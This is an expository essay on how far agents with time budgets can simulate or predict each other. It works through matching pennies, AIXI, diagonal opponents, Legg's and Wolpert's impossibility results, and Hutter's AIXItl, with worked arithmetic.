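# Simulating other agents on a limited time budget, and what it means for bounded versions of AIXI

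## Agents, time budgets and what it means to simulate an opponent

An agent that has another agent's source code can run it to find out what the other will do. But this takes computing time that the agent usually needs to work out its own move. Game theorists and computer scientists have studied this problem, which is most severe when the two agents have equally fast machines. It is also important for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that researchers have tried to scale down to run on real computers.

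Matching pennies is a small example of the problem. Two players each put down a penny at the same time, showing heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the pennies match, and Player 2 wins if they differ. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives the winner of each round a payoff of 1 and the loser 0. In the table, Player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
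|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Two programs play this game repeatedly, A as Player 1 and B as Player 2. Each has the other's source code and may use one million computing steps per round. If A could run B to the end with a few steps to spare, it would know which side B will choose, put down the same side and win. B could win by running A and putting down the opposite side. They can't both succeed, because one of them must lose the round. If both try anyway, A runs a copy of B, which runs a copy of A, which runs another copy of B, and so on, and no copy ever chooses a side. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe this infinite loop for agents that try to run each other in *Embedded Agency*. Here the million-step limit stops the loop, but both programs have then used up their steps without learning what the other will choose, so they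 have to guess.

### Cycles, policies and the time budget

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. An agent interacts with its environment in cycles, each time taking an action and then receiving a percept, which is an observation together with a reward (a number that measures how well the agent is doing). The history is the list of all past actions and percepts. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy as a function from histories to probabilities over the agent's next action. An environment is a function from a history and the latest action to probabilities over the next percept.

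From A's side, B is part of the environment. A faces the rules of matching pennies combined with B's policy, and Leike and colleagues call this combination the agent's subjective environment. In Hutter's agent model (*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, 2003), the agent and environment take turns, whereas the players in matching pennies move simultaneously. Hutter's solution is to withhold the agent's current action from the environment until the agent has received its percept for that cycle, so B's move cannot depend on A's current move.

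None of these definitions includes computing time. A policy fixes which action follows which history, but not how long the agent takes to compute it. The time budget is the number of computing steps an agent may use in one cycle, which is a million for A and B. The agent uses this budget both to run any models of other agents and to choose its object-level action, the thing it does in the environment. In matching pennies, this choice takes almost no computation once A knows B's penny, but a chess player who knew the opponent's next reply for certain would still have to search for a good move.

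### Simulation and prediction

Prediction here means forecasting what an agent will do, by any method. Simulation is one such method, in which the predictor runs the agent's program, or a copy of it, step by step and reads the output.

Suppose B stops running A and instead plays heads, heads, tails, over and over. A could count B's past moves, see that heads is more common, and always answer with heads. This would win two rounds in three and take only a few steps per round. Game theorists call this method fictitious play. The agent treats its opponent as a coin with a fixed bias, estimates the bias from past rounds and plays the best reply. A would win every round if it ran B's code instead. If B took its moves from the binary digits of π, heads and tails would come up about equally often, so A would win about half the rounds by counting and still win all of them by running B's code.

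Simulation is the most general method because it needs only the opponent's code, the input and enough steps. It does not require a pattern in the opponent's behaviour or a theory of how the opponent works. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that if the game and all the opponents are computable, one Turing machine (the standard formal model of a computer) can simulate them all from a single player's point of view. Their observation assumes no limit on the number of steps. Even then, if B tosses a real coin, A can learn the odds from a copy of B but not how the coin will land.

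Simulation also takes the most computation, because the predictor has to run every step the opponent takes. Each simulated step usually takes the predictor more than one step of its own, and the number it takes is the slowdown factor, *s*. With *s* = 2, simulating an opponent that thinks for 400,000 steps takes A 800,000 steps and leaves 200,000 for everything else. An opponent that thinks for 600,000 steps needs 1.2 million, which exceeds A's budget. Hutter assumes in his time estimates that one Turing machine can simulate another in linear time, which treats *s* as a constant however long the program runs.

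### Nash equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

What should a player do who cannot out-predict the other? The usual answer in game theory is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own. In matching pennies, say B plays heads with probability *q*. A then earns *q* on average from heads and 1 − *q* from tails, so unless *q* is exactly one half, A has a better side to play. B can exploit A's bias by the same reasoning. The only equilibrium is for both to toss fair coins, which gives each an average of 1/2 per round. (In an ε-Nash equilibrium, a looser notion that many theorems use, every player comes within a small amount ε of its best possible result.)

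B can flip a fair coin in almost no computing time, and A then gains nothing by simulating B. Even with a perfect simulation, A would learn only that the odds are even. So in this game, simulation can be worth the computing time only against an opponent that departs from the equilibrium, for instance because it has no source of randomness.

Forecasts serve a different purpose in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Leike uses these payoffs, with Player 1's listed first.

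| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate** | 3/4, 3/4 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1: defect** | 1, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting yields 1/4 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each player 1/4, while mutual cooperation would give each 3/4. Predicting a fixed move doesn't help the agent, because defecting is the best reply to either move. Prediction becomes useful when the opponent's move depends on the agent's own, as in repeated play, where an opponent may cooperate only as long as the agent does, or between programs that can read each other's code. A program may then simulate its opponent to check whether cooperation is safe, rather than to beat it as in matching pennies.

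### AIXI

A and B have each other's code. Most agents have to work out what they are dealing with from experience, and AIXI is Hutter's formal answer to how an agent could do that in any computable environment. In the notation of Demski and Garrabrant, AIXI's action in cycle *k* is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \ldots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

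Here *k* is the current cycle and *m* is the last cycle the agent plans for. *a*, *o* and *r* stand for action, observation and reward, each with the number of its cycle. *U* is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. *q* is a program for *U*, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program *q* that turns the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ into exactly the observations and rewards *o*₁*r*₁ to *o*ₘ*r*ₘ. Each such program is a candidate for the true environment and has weight 2 to the minus its length. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one millionth, so simple candidates dominate. The first *k* − 1 cycles have already happened, and AIXI learns only by dropping programs that fail to reproduce them from the sum.

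The formula also covers planning. The square bracket holds the total reward from the current cycle to cycle *m*. To its left, maxima and sums alternate. For each future cycle, the agent takes the action with the best prospects and sums over the percepts that might follow, weighted by the surviving programs. The "arg max" at the front selects the first action of the best plan. Against an opponent that repeats heads, heads, tails forever, AIXI should learn the pattern fairly soon, because a very short program produces it.

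The formula is poorly suited to a machine with a time budget for two reasons. First, it weights a program by its length alone, so a 20-bit program that needs a trillion steps per cycle counts as much as a 20-bit program that needs ten. Second, planning takes many steps. Each cycle of matching pennies has two possible actions and two possible rewards, which makes four continuations, so a plan that looks ten rounds ahead has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 branches. Just visiting each branch once would exceed A's budget of a million steps, before A had run any candidate programs.

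AIXI is uncomputable because some programs never finish, and no general procedure can separate them from the programs that do. Leike proved that AIXI is not even limit computable, meaning no program can produce a series of answers that eventually settles on AIXI's choices. For any ε, some limit computable agent comes within ε of AIXI's performance, but nobody can tell in advance how long its answers will take to settle. Leike also showed that AIXI can behave very badly under an unlucky choice of prior weights, which weakens Hutter's claim that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

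The most important assumption for simulation is that the environment waits however long AIXI takes to choose its next action after each percept. Hutter illustrates this with RSA, an encryption scheme that an attacker can break by factoring a very large number. Factoring takes an enormous number of steps, but Hutter counts the task as easy for AIXI because the decryption rule is short and the agent needs few cycles to learn it; with AIXI, he writes, "we are not talking about computation time". An opponent that thinks for a million steps per round therefore poses no difficulty for such an agent. For agents with limited computation time, Hutter constructed AIXI*tl*, a computable version that gives every candidate program a fixed number of steps per cycle.

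### Hypothesis classes and the grain of truth

An agent's hypothesis class is the set of environments or policies to which it gives positive probability before seeing any evidence. Bayes' rule only moves probability around within this set, so the agent can never assign positive probability to an opponent outside it.

An agent's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the policies the other agents actually follow. The formal definition by Wyeth and colleagues also requires each agent's best policy, given its own prior, to belong to the class of policies the others consider possible.

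The second requirement is the hard one, as the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows. Leike and colleagues consider a class of policies that each cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. An agent that expects to meet a policy from this class does best with another policy from the class. Two such agents therefore have a grain of truth about each other, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. Either outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property because the best reply now lies outside the class. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it learns about. AIXI is an extreme case. Its hypothesis class contains every computable environment, but AIXI is not computable,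 so when two AIXIs play each other, each is outside the other's class. One way around this is to use reflective oracles, which can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies them to this problem.

Time limits can create a similar gap even between computable agents. If A considers only opponents that it can run within its million steps, an opponent that uses a full million steps of its own may well fall outside A's hypothesis class, no matter how simple its code is.

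Three questions remain. The first is how many steps it takes to simulate another agent, and whether an agent ever has enough steps to simulate an equal. The second is how an agent with a fixed budget should divide its steps between simulating others and working out its own action. The third is what happens to bounded versions of AIXI when every candidate program, including those that simulate other agents, has to finish within a time limit.

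## Why an agent cannot fully simulate an equal within the same time

Suppose A has a time budget of *T* steps per cycle and spends a fraction *f* of it running a copy of B. Each step of B takes A *s* steps, so the copy has completed *fT*/*s* steps when A has to stop. If B takes *T*<sub>B</sub> steps to choose its move, A sees the move only when

$$T_B \le \frac{fT}{s}, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad T \ge \frac{s}{f}\,T_B.$$

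With half the budget for the simulation and a slowdown factor of 10, A needs 20 times as many steps as B. A could give more of its budget to the copy, but even at *f* = 0.9 it would need about 11 times B's steps. A slowdown factor of exactly 1 wouldn't help against an equal either, because a copy that runs for a million steps uses up A's whole million and leaves nothing for A's own move. (To get *s* below 1, A would have to find a faster program with the same output as B, and it would then no longer be running B step by step.)

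In matching pennies, A needs to simulate B only once per round, because B moves without seeing A's penny. In a game where B replies to A's action, A may need to simulate the reply to each of *m* possible actions, which multiplies the required steps by *m*. With the same *f* and *s* as above, a chess player with 30 legal moves would need 600 times as many steps as the opponent to simulate every reply.

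### Two agents that simulate each other

Suppose A and B play matching pennies with a budget of a million steps each, and each spends half its budget simulating a copy of the other. With *s* = 10, each simulated step takes ten steps to run, so A can simulate 50,000 steps of B. The copy's behavior during those steps depends on the budget value A gives it as input.

In the first version, A sets the copy's budget to the 50,000 steps it will really get. The copy spends half of these on its own copy of A, which gets 2,500 steps. The next copy down gets 125, and the one after that gets about 6. Half of six steps is too few to simulate even one step, so the last copy plays a default move, say heads. Every program above it then plays the best reply to the move it simulated, which means copies of A match that move and copies of B play the opposite.

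| Program | Budget in steps | Move |
|---|---|---|
| A itself | 1,000,000 | heads |
| copy of B | 50,000 | heads |
| copy of A | 2,500 | tails |
| copy of B | 125 | tails |
| copy of A | 6 | heads (default) |

A finishes its simulation and plays heads. But it simulated a copy of B with 50,000 steps, and the real B has a million. The real B runs a longer chain of simulations, which ends in a six-step copy of B. If that copy's default is heads, the resulting chain of replies leads the real B to play heads, and A wins. If the default is tails, the real B plays tails and A loses. A's computation is the same in both cases because its chain contains no six-step copy of B.

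In the second version, A leaves the copy's settings alone, so the copy runs the same code as B. The copy plans for a million steps and begins by setting aside 500,000 to simulate A. A can simulate only 50,000 of those steps, so it cuts the copy off a tenth of the way through its simulation phase, before the copy chooses a move. Even if A used its whole budget on the copy, it would get only a fifth of the way through that phase. These figures illustrate the inequality and are not from a published paper.

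### The predictor and the avoider

Philosophers argued over the same situation in the 1960s. Michael Scriven had claimed that human choices can be unpredictable in principle, whatever the laws of physics. He imagined an avoider who knows everything the predictor knows and wants above all to escape prediction. The avoider repeats the predictor's calculation to learn the prediction, then does something else.

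Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that Scriven's argument has a hidden premise. The predictor has to do enough calculation to finish, or its failure is uninteresting, and the avoider has to do enough to learn what to avoid. How much each one needs depends on how much the other does, and Scriven assumed that some pair of amounts is enough for both. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise and find no reason to accept it. If only the predictor finishes, its prediction is right, and if the predictor doesn't finish, it has to guess.

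If A forecasts B's move by simulating B step by step, B cannot also repeat that forecast and then do the opposite. A's forecast must take at least as many steps as B's whole choice, since A has to run all of it. But B's choice would have to take more steps than A's forecast, since B would run that forecast and then act on it, which contradicts the first requirement.

Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor, some avoider has enough calculating power to defeat it, but Scriven needed the stronger claim that a single avoider could defeat every predictor. They considered granting Scriven an avoider with unlimited calculating power, who postpones the choice until the calculation is done. But an unlimited predictor could wait just as long, and then neither would ever stop.

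### What one simulated step costs

The slowdown factor of 10 is an assumption, and the true figure depends on the machines. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on one or more tapes. A universal machine has a fixed number of tapes but must imitate machines with any number. Hartmanis and Stearns showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (1965) that one tape can do the work of many in the square of the original time. A year later, in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines*, Hennie and Stearns reduced this to about *n* log *n* steps for *n* steps of the original, using two tapes.

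The original machine's heads move independently, but the imitating machine stores all the tape contents side by side on one tape under a single head, so it has to bring the symbols to the head. Shifting everything at every step could take *n*² steps in total. Hennie and Stearns divide the tape on each side of the head into areas of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on columns, with some spare room in each, so that most shifts disturb only the smallest areas. A rearrangement that reaches the *i*-th area takes a number of steps proportional to 2<sup>*i*</sup>, but is needed for at most about one in every 2<sup>*i*−2</sup> simulated steps. Rearrangements of each size therefore take at most about a constant times *n* steps in total, and since there are about log₂ *n* sizes, the whole simulation takes at most about a constant times *n* log₂ *n* steps.

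With this construction, *s* is not quite constant. It grows with the logarithm of the running time (about 20 for a million steps and 40 for a trillion), multiplied by a constant that depends on the machine being imitated. Hutter's assumption of linear-time simulation leaves out this growth, but it is more accurate for ordinary programming languages. According to *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013), interpreters for languages such as Scheme and Prolog typically multiply a program's running time by a factor that depends on the program but not on how long it runs. In the worst case, however, that factor is the size of all the data the program holds in memory.

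Constant factors matter little in the theory of Turing machines, because a designer can rebuild a machine to do several of its old steps in one. Hennie and Stearns use this trick to remove their own constant. The trick gives A no advantage over an equal, since B's designer can use it too. But it means that theorems of this kind can't be used to determine whether *s* is 2 or 10 for a given pair of agents.

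### The diagonal opponent

So far A has forecast B only by running it. No deterministic method can forecast every possible opponent in less time than the opponent takes, because one possible opponent is the diagonal opponent, which runs A's forecasting program, reads off the move that A expects, and makes the other one. If A forecasts heads and puts down heads to match, the diagonal opponent puts down tails, and it wins every round this way.

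If A's forecast takes *P* steps, an opponent that reads and interprets A's code needs about *sP* steps to reproduce the forecast, plus a few to switch the answer. With *s* = 10 and a budget of a million steps, it can defeat any forecast that takes less than about 100,000 steps. An opponent designed against one particular A can do better, because its designer can build A's forecasting routine directly into it. On the same kind of machine, the routine then runs at full speed, so the opponent needs only slightly more than *P* steps and can defeat a forecast that takes A 500,000 or even 900,000 steps.

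Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, gives a compact version of the proof. He numbers all the programs that answer yes or no, calls them deciders, and sets a time limit *T* that depends on the length of the input. If a decider hasn't answered by then, its answer counts as no. Suppose some program *f* could work out any decider's answer to any question within the same limit. A program *g* could then take a question numbered *k*, use *f*'s method to find decider *k*'s answer to it, and give the opposite answer. Apart from switching the answer, *g* does only what *f* does, so it also meets the limit and is itself one of the numbered deciders. On the question with its own number, *g* would have to give the opposite of its own answer. This is impossible, so no such *f* exists, and any general method of forecasting deciders must sometimes take longer than the decider does.

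The proof shows only that the forecaster sometimes can't predict a decision correctly in time. It constructs one such decision and doesn't show how common they are. It therefore doesn't establish Lloyd's claim, earlier in the paper, that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must do, on average, at least as much computation as we do.

Hennie and Stearns use a similar construction to measure how much extra time a machine needs to solve problems that machines with less time can't. Their result is a form of the time hierarchy theorem. Let *T*(*n*) and *U*(*n*) be two time limits for inputs of length *n*. If *U*(*n*) grows faster than *T*(*n*) log *T*(*n*), there is a yes-or-no problem that some machine can solve within *U*(*n*) steps and no machine can solve within *T*(*n*) steps. Hartmanis and Stearns had needed *U*(*n*) to grow faster than the square of *T*(*n*), and the improvement comes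 entirely from faster simulation.

The machine in the proof, called *D*, is a diagonal opponent with an alarm clock. It reads its input as a number *i* and simulates the *i*-th two-tape machine on that same input, while counting down from *U*(*n*). If the simulation finishes in time, *D* gives the opposite answer. If the clock runs out first, *D* answers 0. Any machine that solved *D*'s problem within *T*(*n*) steps would have a two-tape equivalent that takes about *T*(*n*) log *T*(*n*), and this equivalent would have some number *k*. One can write *k* with as many zeros in front as one likes, which lengthens the input and gives *D* more time. With enough zeros, *D* finishes its simulation of machine *k* and contradicts it. (The theorem also requires *U* to be a function that *D* can keep track of while it runs.)

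This result places only a weak limit on forecasting. Hennie and Stearns need *D* to differ from each faster machine on at least one input, so their theorem does not rule out a fast forecaster that is right about *D* nearly all the time.

### Why strong predictors must be complex

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) studied predictors with no time limit. He defined a predictor as a program that takes any finite string of zeros and ones and guesses the next symbol. It learns to predict a sequence if it makes no more errors after some point, even if nobody can say when that point will come.

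No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any such predictor *p*, we can construct a sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of what *p* predicts from the symbols before it. This sequence is computable, and *p* gets every symbol wrong. The program that generates it is barely longer than *p*, because it consists of *p* and a short instruction to invert the output.

Legg measures the complexity of a sequence or predictor by the length of the shortest program that computes it. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* still fails on the sequence built by reversing its predictions, so that sequence must have complexity above *n*. But the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, so the predictor must have complexity of at least about *n*. A short program therefore can't learn every sequence that longer programs produce, however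 much time it has.

The bound is nearly exact. Legg describes a predictor for this class that stores the number of programs of up to *n* bits that produce output forever. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel until that many have written enough symbols, then predicts the next symbol using one whose output matches the sequence so far. For *n* = 1,000, the predictor needs about 1,021 bits plus a fixed overhead.

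Adding randomness to the predictor doesn't solve the problem, because the opposing program can estimate which symbol the predictor is less likely to guess and output that one. This keeps the predictor's success rate close to one half. The argument also works for measures of complexity that include computing time, as long as inverting one symbol takes little computation. Legg adds that his results also apply to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

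*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces a related conflict back to Hilary Putnam's criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. The conflict is between requiring a universal predictor to learn every computable sequence and requiring the predictor itself to be computable. Solomonoff's predictor, which like AIXI weights programs by their length, meets the first requirement but not the second.

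Another of Legg's results points to time as what A lacks for predicting B, rather than the longer program his theorem might suggest. He gives a short, fixed predictor that learns every sequence whose first *n* symbols take fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps to produce, for all large enough *n*. After seeing *n* symbols, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> steps each, discards those that disagree with the past, and uses the first remaining program to predict the next symbol. After 20 symbols, this means running about 2.1 million programs for 2.1 million steps each, or 4.4 trillion steps, not counting any slowdown from simulating them. The sequence's own program would have used at most 2.1 million steps. A short program is therefore enough to predict B when it has millions of times as many steps as B.

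Legg considers limiting the time of both the sequence and its predictor, which is the situation A and B are in. He says this problem is much harder to analyse and leaves it open.

### Two devices that infer each other

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved a limit that applies to anything that predicts, observes or remembers, even a computer with unlimited speed.

Wolpert starts from the set *U* of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions on this set. The setup function *X* gives the device's configuration in a given history, and the conclusion function *Y* gives its final answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. A device weakly infers a quantity if, for every question of the form "does the quantity have this value?", there is a setup with which the device answers correctly in every history where it has that setup. Two devices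 are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other, so configuring the first doesn't restrict how the second can be configured.

The theorem says that no two distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other. The proof takes a few lines. If device 1 infers device 2, it can answer the question "is your conclusion yes?", so it has a setup that guarantees

$$Y_1 = Y_2.$$

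If device 2 infers device 1, it can answer "is your conclusion no?", so it has a setup that guarantees

$$Y_2 = -Y_1.$$

Since the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history *Y*₁ = −*Y*₁, which is impossible for a number that is either 1 or −1. The two setups correspond to the two players in matching pennies, with one device guaranteed to match and the other to differ.

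Wolpert illustrates the theorem with a grid that has a purple and a yellow particle at every position, each with its spin up or down. Choosing a row sets up the purple device, and choosing a column sets up the yellow one. To infer the yellow device, the purple one needs a row where the two spins agree at every position and another where they differ at every position. The yellow device needs two such columns to infer the purple one. But the column where the spins agree would cross the row where they differ, and the spins at that position would have to both agree and differ, which is impossible.

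A second theorem covers strong inference, where one device can reproduce another's conclusion for any setup of that other device, much as a universal Turing machine can run any program. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates this result.

Wolpert's theorems hold even if the prediction arrives after the event, and even if someone has loaded the correct answer into the device beforehand. A and B therefore can't both have guaranteed forecasts of each other, even if both get faster machines. The theorems don't prevent A from predicting B while B fails to predict A, and they don't give the number of steps A would need. Because they concern guaranteed forecasts, two fallible predictors could still each be right about the other most of the time. Separate impossibility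 results deal with agents that try to learn from repeated play how rational opponents behave.

### Opponents that are easier to predict

The basic inequality depends on the steps B actually takes, which can be far fewer than its budget allows. With a million steps, *f* = 1/2 and *s* = 10, A can finish simulating any opponent that stops within 50,000 steps, even one with a budget of a million. A chess program, for example, may play its opening moves from a stored list in almost no time and use its full budget only later in the game. A can therefore simulate the same opponent in some cycles but not in others. It usually can't tell in advance which cycles these are, so it has to limit how many steps of the copy it runs. If the copy reaches the limit without choosing a move, A has used half its budget and learned only that B takes more than 50,000 steps.

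An opponent can also take a long time and still be easy to predict. Suppose B works for 900,000 steps on a calculation, ignores the result and plays heads. A can't run B to the end, but it can learn the move from a few past rounds or from the last lines of B's code. The diagonal arguments show that no shortcut works for all opponents, but they allow shortcuts for particular ones. A long or complicated sequence can also be easy to predict. Legg gives the example of a random string of any length followed by zeros forever. A predictor that always guesses zero makes no more errors once the random part is over.

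Randomness also limits A. If B tosses a real coin, A can learn only the odds of what B will do, and that takes many simulated runs. A hundred runs would typically bring A's estimate to within about five percentage points, but A's 500,000 steps would cover that many only if B stopped within 500 steps.

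## The time-bounded agent AIXItl and its fixed time per program

In the examples so far, A has B's code and needs time for only one simulation. An agent that doesn't know what it is facing has to try many programs, and each gets only a small part of the time budget. Hutter describes two ways to turn AIXI into a computable agent of this kind. One limits the environments the agent considers, and the other, AIXI*tl*, limits the programs that choose its actions.

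Ideally, an agent that takes at most *t* steps per cycle would do at least as well as every other program with the same limit. Hutter doubts that such an agent exists and settles for one that takes a constant times *t*. The constant is very large because the agent needs time for each program of up to *l* bits, and Hutter counts 2<sup>*l*</sup> of them. The examples below use *l* = 20, or about a million programs, and *t* = 1,000,000. Real programs would need far more than 20 bits, but a small *l* keeps the arithmetic easy.

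### A mixture of fast environments

AIXI weighs all computable environments, so an obvious way to save time is to keep only the short and fast ones. Hutter defines this time-limited mixture as

$$\xi^{tl}(e_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n}) = \sum_{\rho\,:\;\ell(\rho)\le l,\;\; t(\rho)\le t} 2^{-\ell(\rho)}\,\rho(e_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})$$

The left side is the weight the agent gives to the percepts *e*₁ to *e*ₙ if it takes the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. Each ρ is a candidate environment, ℓ(ρ) is its length in bits, and *t*(ρ) is the number of steps it takes to compute a probability. As *l* and *t* grow without limit, the mixture becomes the one AIXI uses.

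The agent plans with this mixture as AIXI does, by searching a tree of possible futures. If it looks *h* cycles ahead and has |*A*| possible actions and |*E*| possible percepts, the time per cycle is of the order

$$|A|^h\,|E|^h\cdot 2^l\cdot t$$

For ten rounds of matching pennies, the tree has 4¹⁰ branches, which gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ steps per cycle. An agent that knew the true environment from the start and searched the same tree by brute force would take about 10¹² steps, so not knowing the environment multiplies the time by 2<sup>*l*</sup>.

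Hutter thinks this result is of little practical use. In chess, the agent can match any brute-force player if it has 2<sup>*l*</sup> times as long to think, but a brute-force player with a reasonable amount of time plays very badly. The agent also restarts its calculations in every cycle, while nearly every useful AI system builds on its earlier calculations. Hutter (2000) had already concluded in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* that time-limited mixtures are suitable for predicting sequences but fail as a replacement for AIXI's own mixture.

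The restriction to fast environments is hardest to defend when the environment is another player. Hutter expects the environments in many prediction and classification problems to be quick to compute. In strategic games, he writes, the environment is usually a complex player whose behaviour is hard to calculate, although that player may have limited abilities too.

### How AIXI*tl* chooses an action

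AIXI*tl* runs policies instead of environments. In each cycle, every candidate program outputs an action and a number *w*, its claim, which estimates the future reward if the program chooses all actions from now on. AIXI*tl* takes the action with the highest claim.

A program could win this contest just by printing a huge number, so AIXI*tl* needs some way to exclude inflated claims. Hutter compares each claim with the program's true value:

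$$V^{p} = \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,(r_k+\ldots+r_m)$$

The sum runs over every environment program *q* that fits the history, and the bracket contains the rewards that policy *p* would collect in *q* from the current cycle *k* to the last planned cycle *m*. The environment programs have no limit on length or running time. Hutter calls *p* a valid approximation, written VA(*p*), if its claimed value never exceeds *V*<sup>*p*</sup> in any cycle, after any history.

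No program can compute *V*<sup>*p*</sup> exactly, but a program can compute a lower bound on it. A candidate can run some of the environments for a limited time, add up the weighted rewards, and ignore the rest. If rewards are never negative, the total can't exceed *V*<sup>*p*</sup>, and this can be proved from the candidate's code. Hutter shows that, given more and more time, candidates of this type produce lower bounds that approach the value of AIXI's best plan.

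The algorithm starts with a preparation that it carries out only once:

1. Write out every binary string of length *l*<sub>P</sub> and read it as a proof in a fixed logical system. Keep each program *p* for which one of the strings proves VA(*p*).
2. Discard programs longer than *l* bits.
3. Put an alarm on each remaining program. If it hasn't produced an output after *t* steps in some cycle, stop it and record a claim of zero with an arbitrary action.

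It then repeats the following in every cycle:

4. Run all the remaining programs on the history. Each continues from where it was in the previous cycle and can use the notes on its own work tape.
5. Take the action that comes with the highest claim.
6. Receive the next percept and add it to the history.

If AIXI*tl* doesn't take the action a program suggests in one cycle, it still considers that program in later cycles, because the program may then make the best suggestion. The history the program receives contains the actions that AIXI*tl* took, even where the program had suggested others.

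### What Hutter's theorem guarantees

Hutter's optimality theorem (his Theorem 14) covers every program of at most *l* bits that takes at most *t* steps per cycle and has a proof of VA(*p*) no longer than *l*<sub>P</sub>. In every cycle and after every history, AIXI*tl* makes a claim at least as high as that of any such program. The theorem also gives the resources the algorithm needs. The last column of the table leaves out constants and uses *l*<sub>P</sub> = 100.

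| | Order of growth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time per cycle | 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t* | 1.05 × 10¹² steps |
| Setup time | *l*<sub>P</sub>² × 2<sup>*l*<sub>P</sub></sup> | 1.3 × 10³⁴ steps |
| Size of AIXI*tl*'s own program | log(*l* × *t* × *l*<sub>P</sub>) | 31 bits |

A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 400 million years for this setup. A 100-bit proof is only about a dozen characters of text, far too short to prove anything of interest. Hutter admits that the setup will normally take much longer than all the cycles that follow, because a proof about a program is much longer than the program.

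Hutter lists other limits. Some programs may choose good actions without being able to justify them with a high claim. For others, VA(*p*) may be true but have no proof, or only a very long one. AIXI*tl* also has to let programs take over from each other in the middle of a plan. He compares this to chess, where continuing another player's strategy mid-game is usually very hard, though replacing the player between games is easy.

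The theorem compares claims, and a claim may be far too low. Suppose a program claims 5 in one cycle and only 1 in the next, although its plan is still worth 5. Another program that claims 2 then takes over and may ruin the plan. AIXI*tl* had the highest claim in both cycles, but it could have collected more reward by staying with the first program.

For predicting opponents, the theorem is still a strong result. AIXI*tl*'s list includes every forecasting method that fits into *l* bits and *t* steps and leads to high claims with short enough proofs, even if no one has thought of the method. This leaves open whether simulating another AIXI*tl* can be one of these methods.

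### Why no candidate can simulate an equal AIXI*tl*

Suppose A and B both run AIXI*tl* with the same *l*, *t* and *l*<sub>P</sub>. For A to simulate B, one of A's candidates has to contain B's code and run it.

The code can be short enough. Most of it is a fixed part, which contains the logical system, the proof checker and a universal machine. The rest states the three bounds. Writing a number takes only about as many bits as its base-2 logarithm, so doubling *t* adds just one bit to the code. The fixed part won't fit into 20 bits, but if it took 10,000, then *l* = 10,100 would leave enough room for it and the bounds, even with *t* and *l*<sub>P</sub> in the millions.

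Time is the real obstacle. A candidate has *t* steps per cycle, while B may use 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t*. With *l* = 20, the candidate would need a slice about a million times larger than the one it has, or ten million times larger with a slowdown factor of 10. Raising *t* doesn't help, because B's cost rises by the same factor:

| Slice per candidate | B's steps per cycle | Slice needed ÷ slice available |
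|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1.05 × 10¹² | 1,048,576 |
| 10⁹ | 1.05 × 10¹⁵ | 1,048,576 |
| 10¹² | 1.05 × 10¹⁸ | 1,048,576 |

In the inequality *T* ≥ (*s*/*f*) × *T*<sub>B</sub> from the previous section, AIXI*tl* fixes *f* at 2<sup>−*l*</sup> for every candidate. Increasing *l*, so that B's code fits, reduces *f*.

A can simulate a weaker AIXI*tl*. If A's slices are 10¹⁴ steps long, its candidates could run a rival with slices of 10⁶ steps, even at a slowdown factor of 10. But A would then take about 10²⁰ steps per cycle, and B could keep the simulation from finishing in time by enlarging its own slices.

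The actual number of steps may be well below 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t*, because many programs have no proof and others finish early. But the obstacle remains even with only a few candidates. Suppose one of them simulates the opponent in full, whichever side it plays. B has the same list as A, so B runs this candidate too, and the two simulate each other in an endless chain of copies. The time limit stops the chain after *t* steps, but by then A's candidate has also run out of time.

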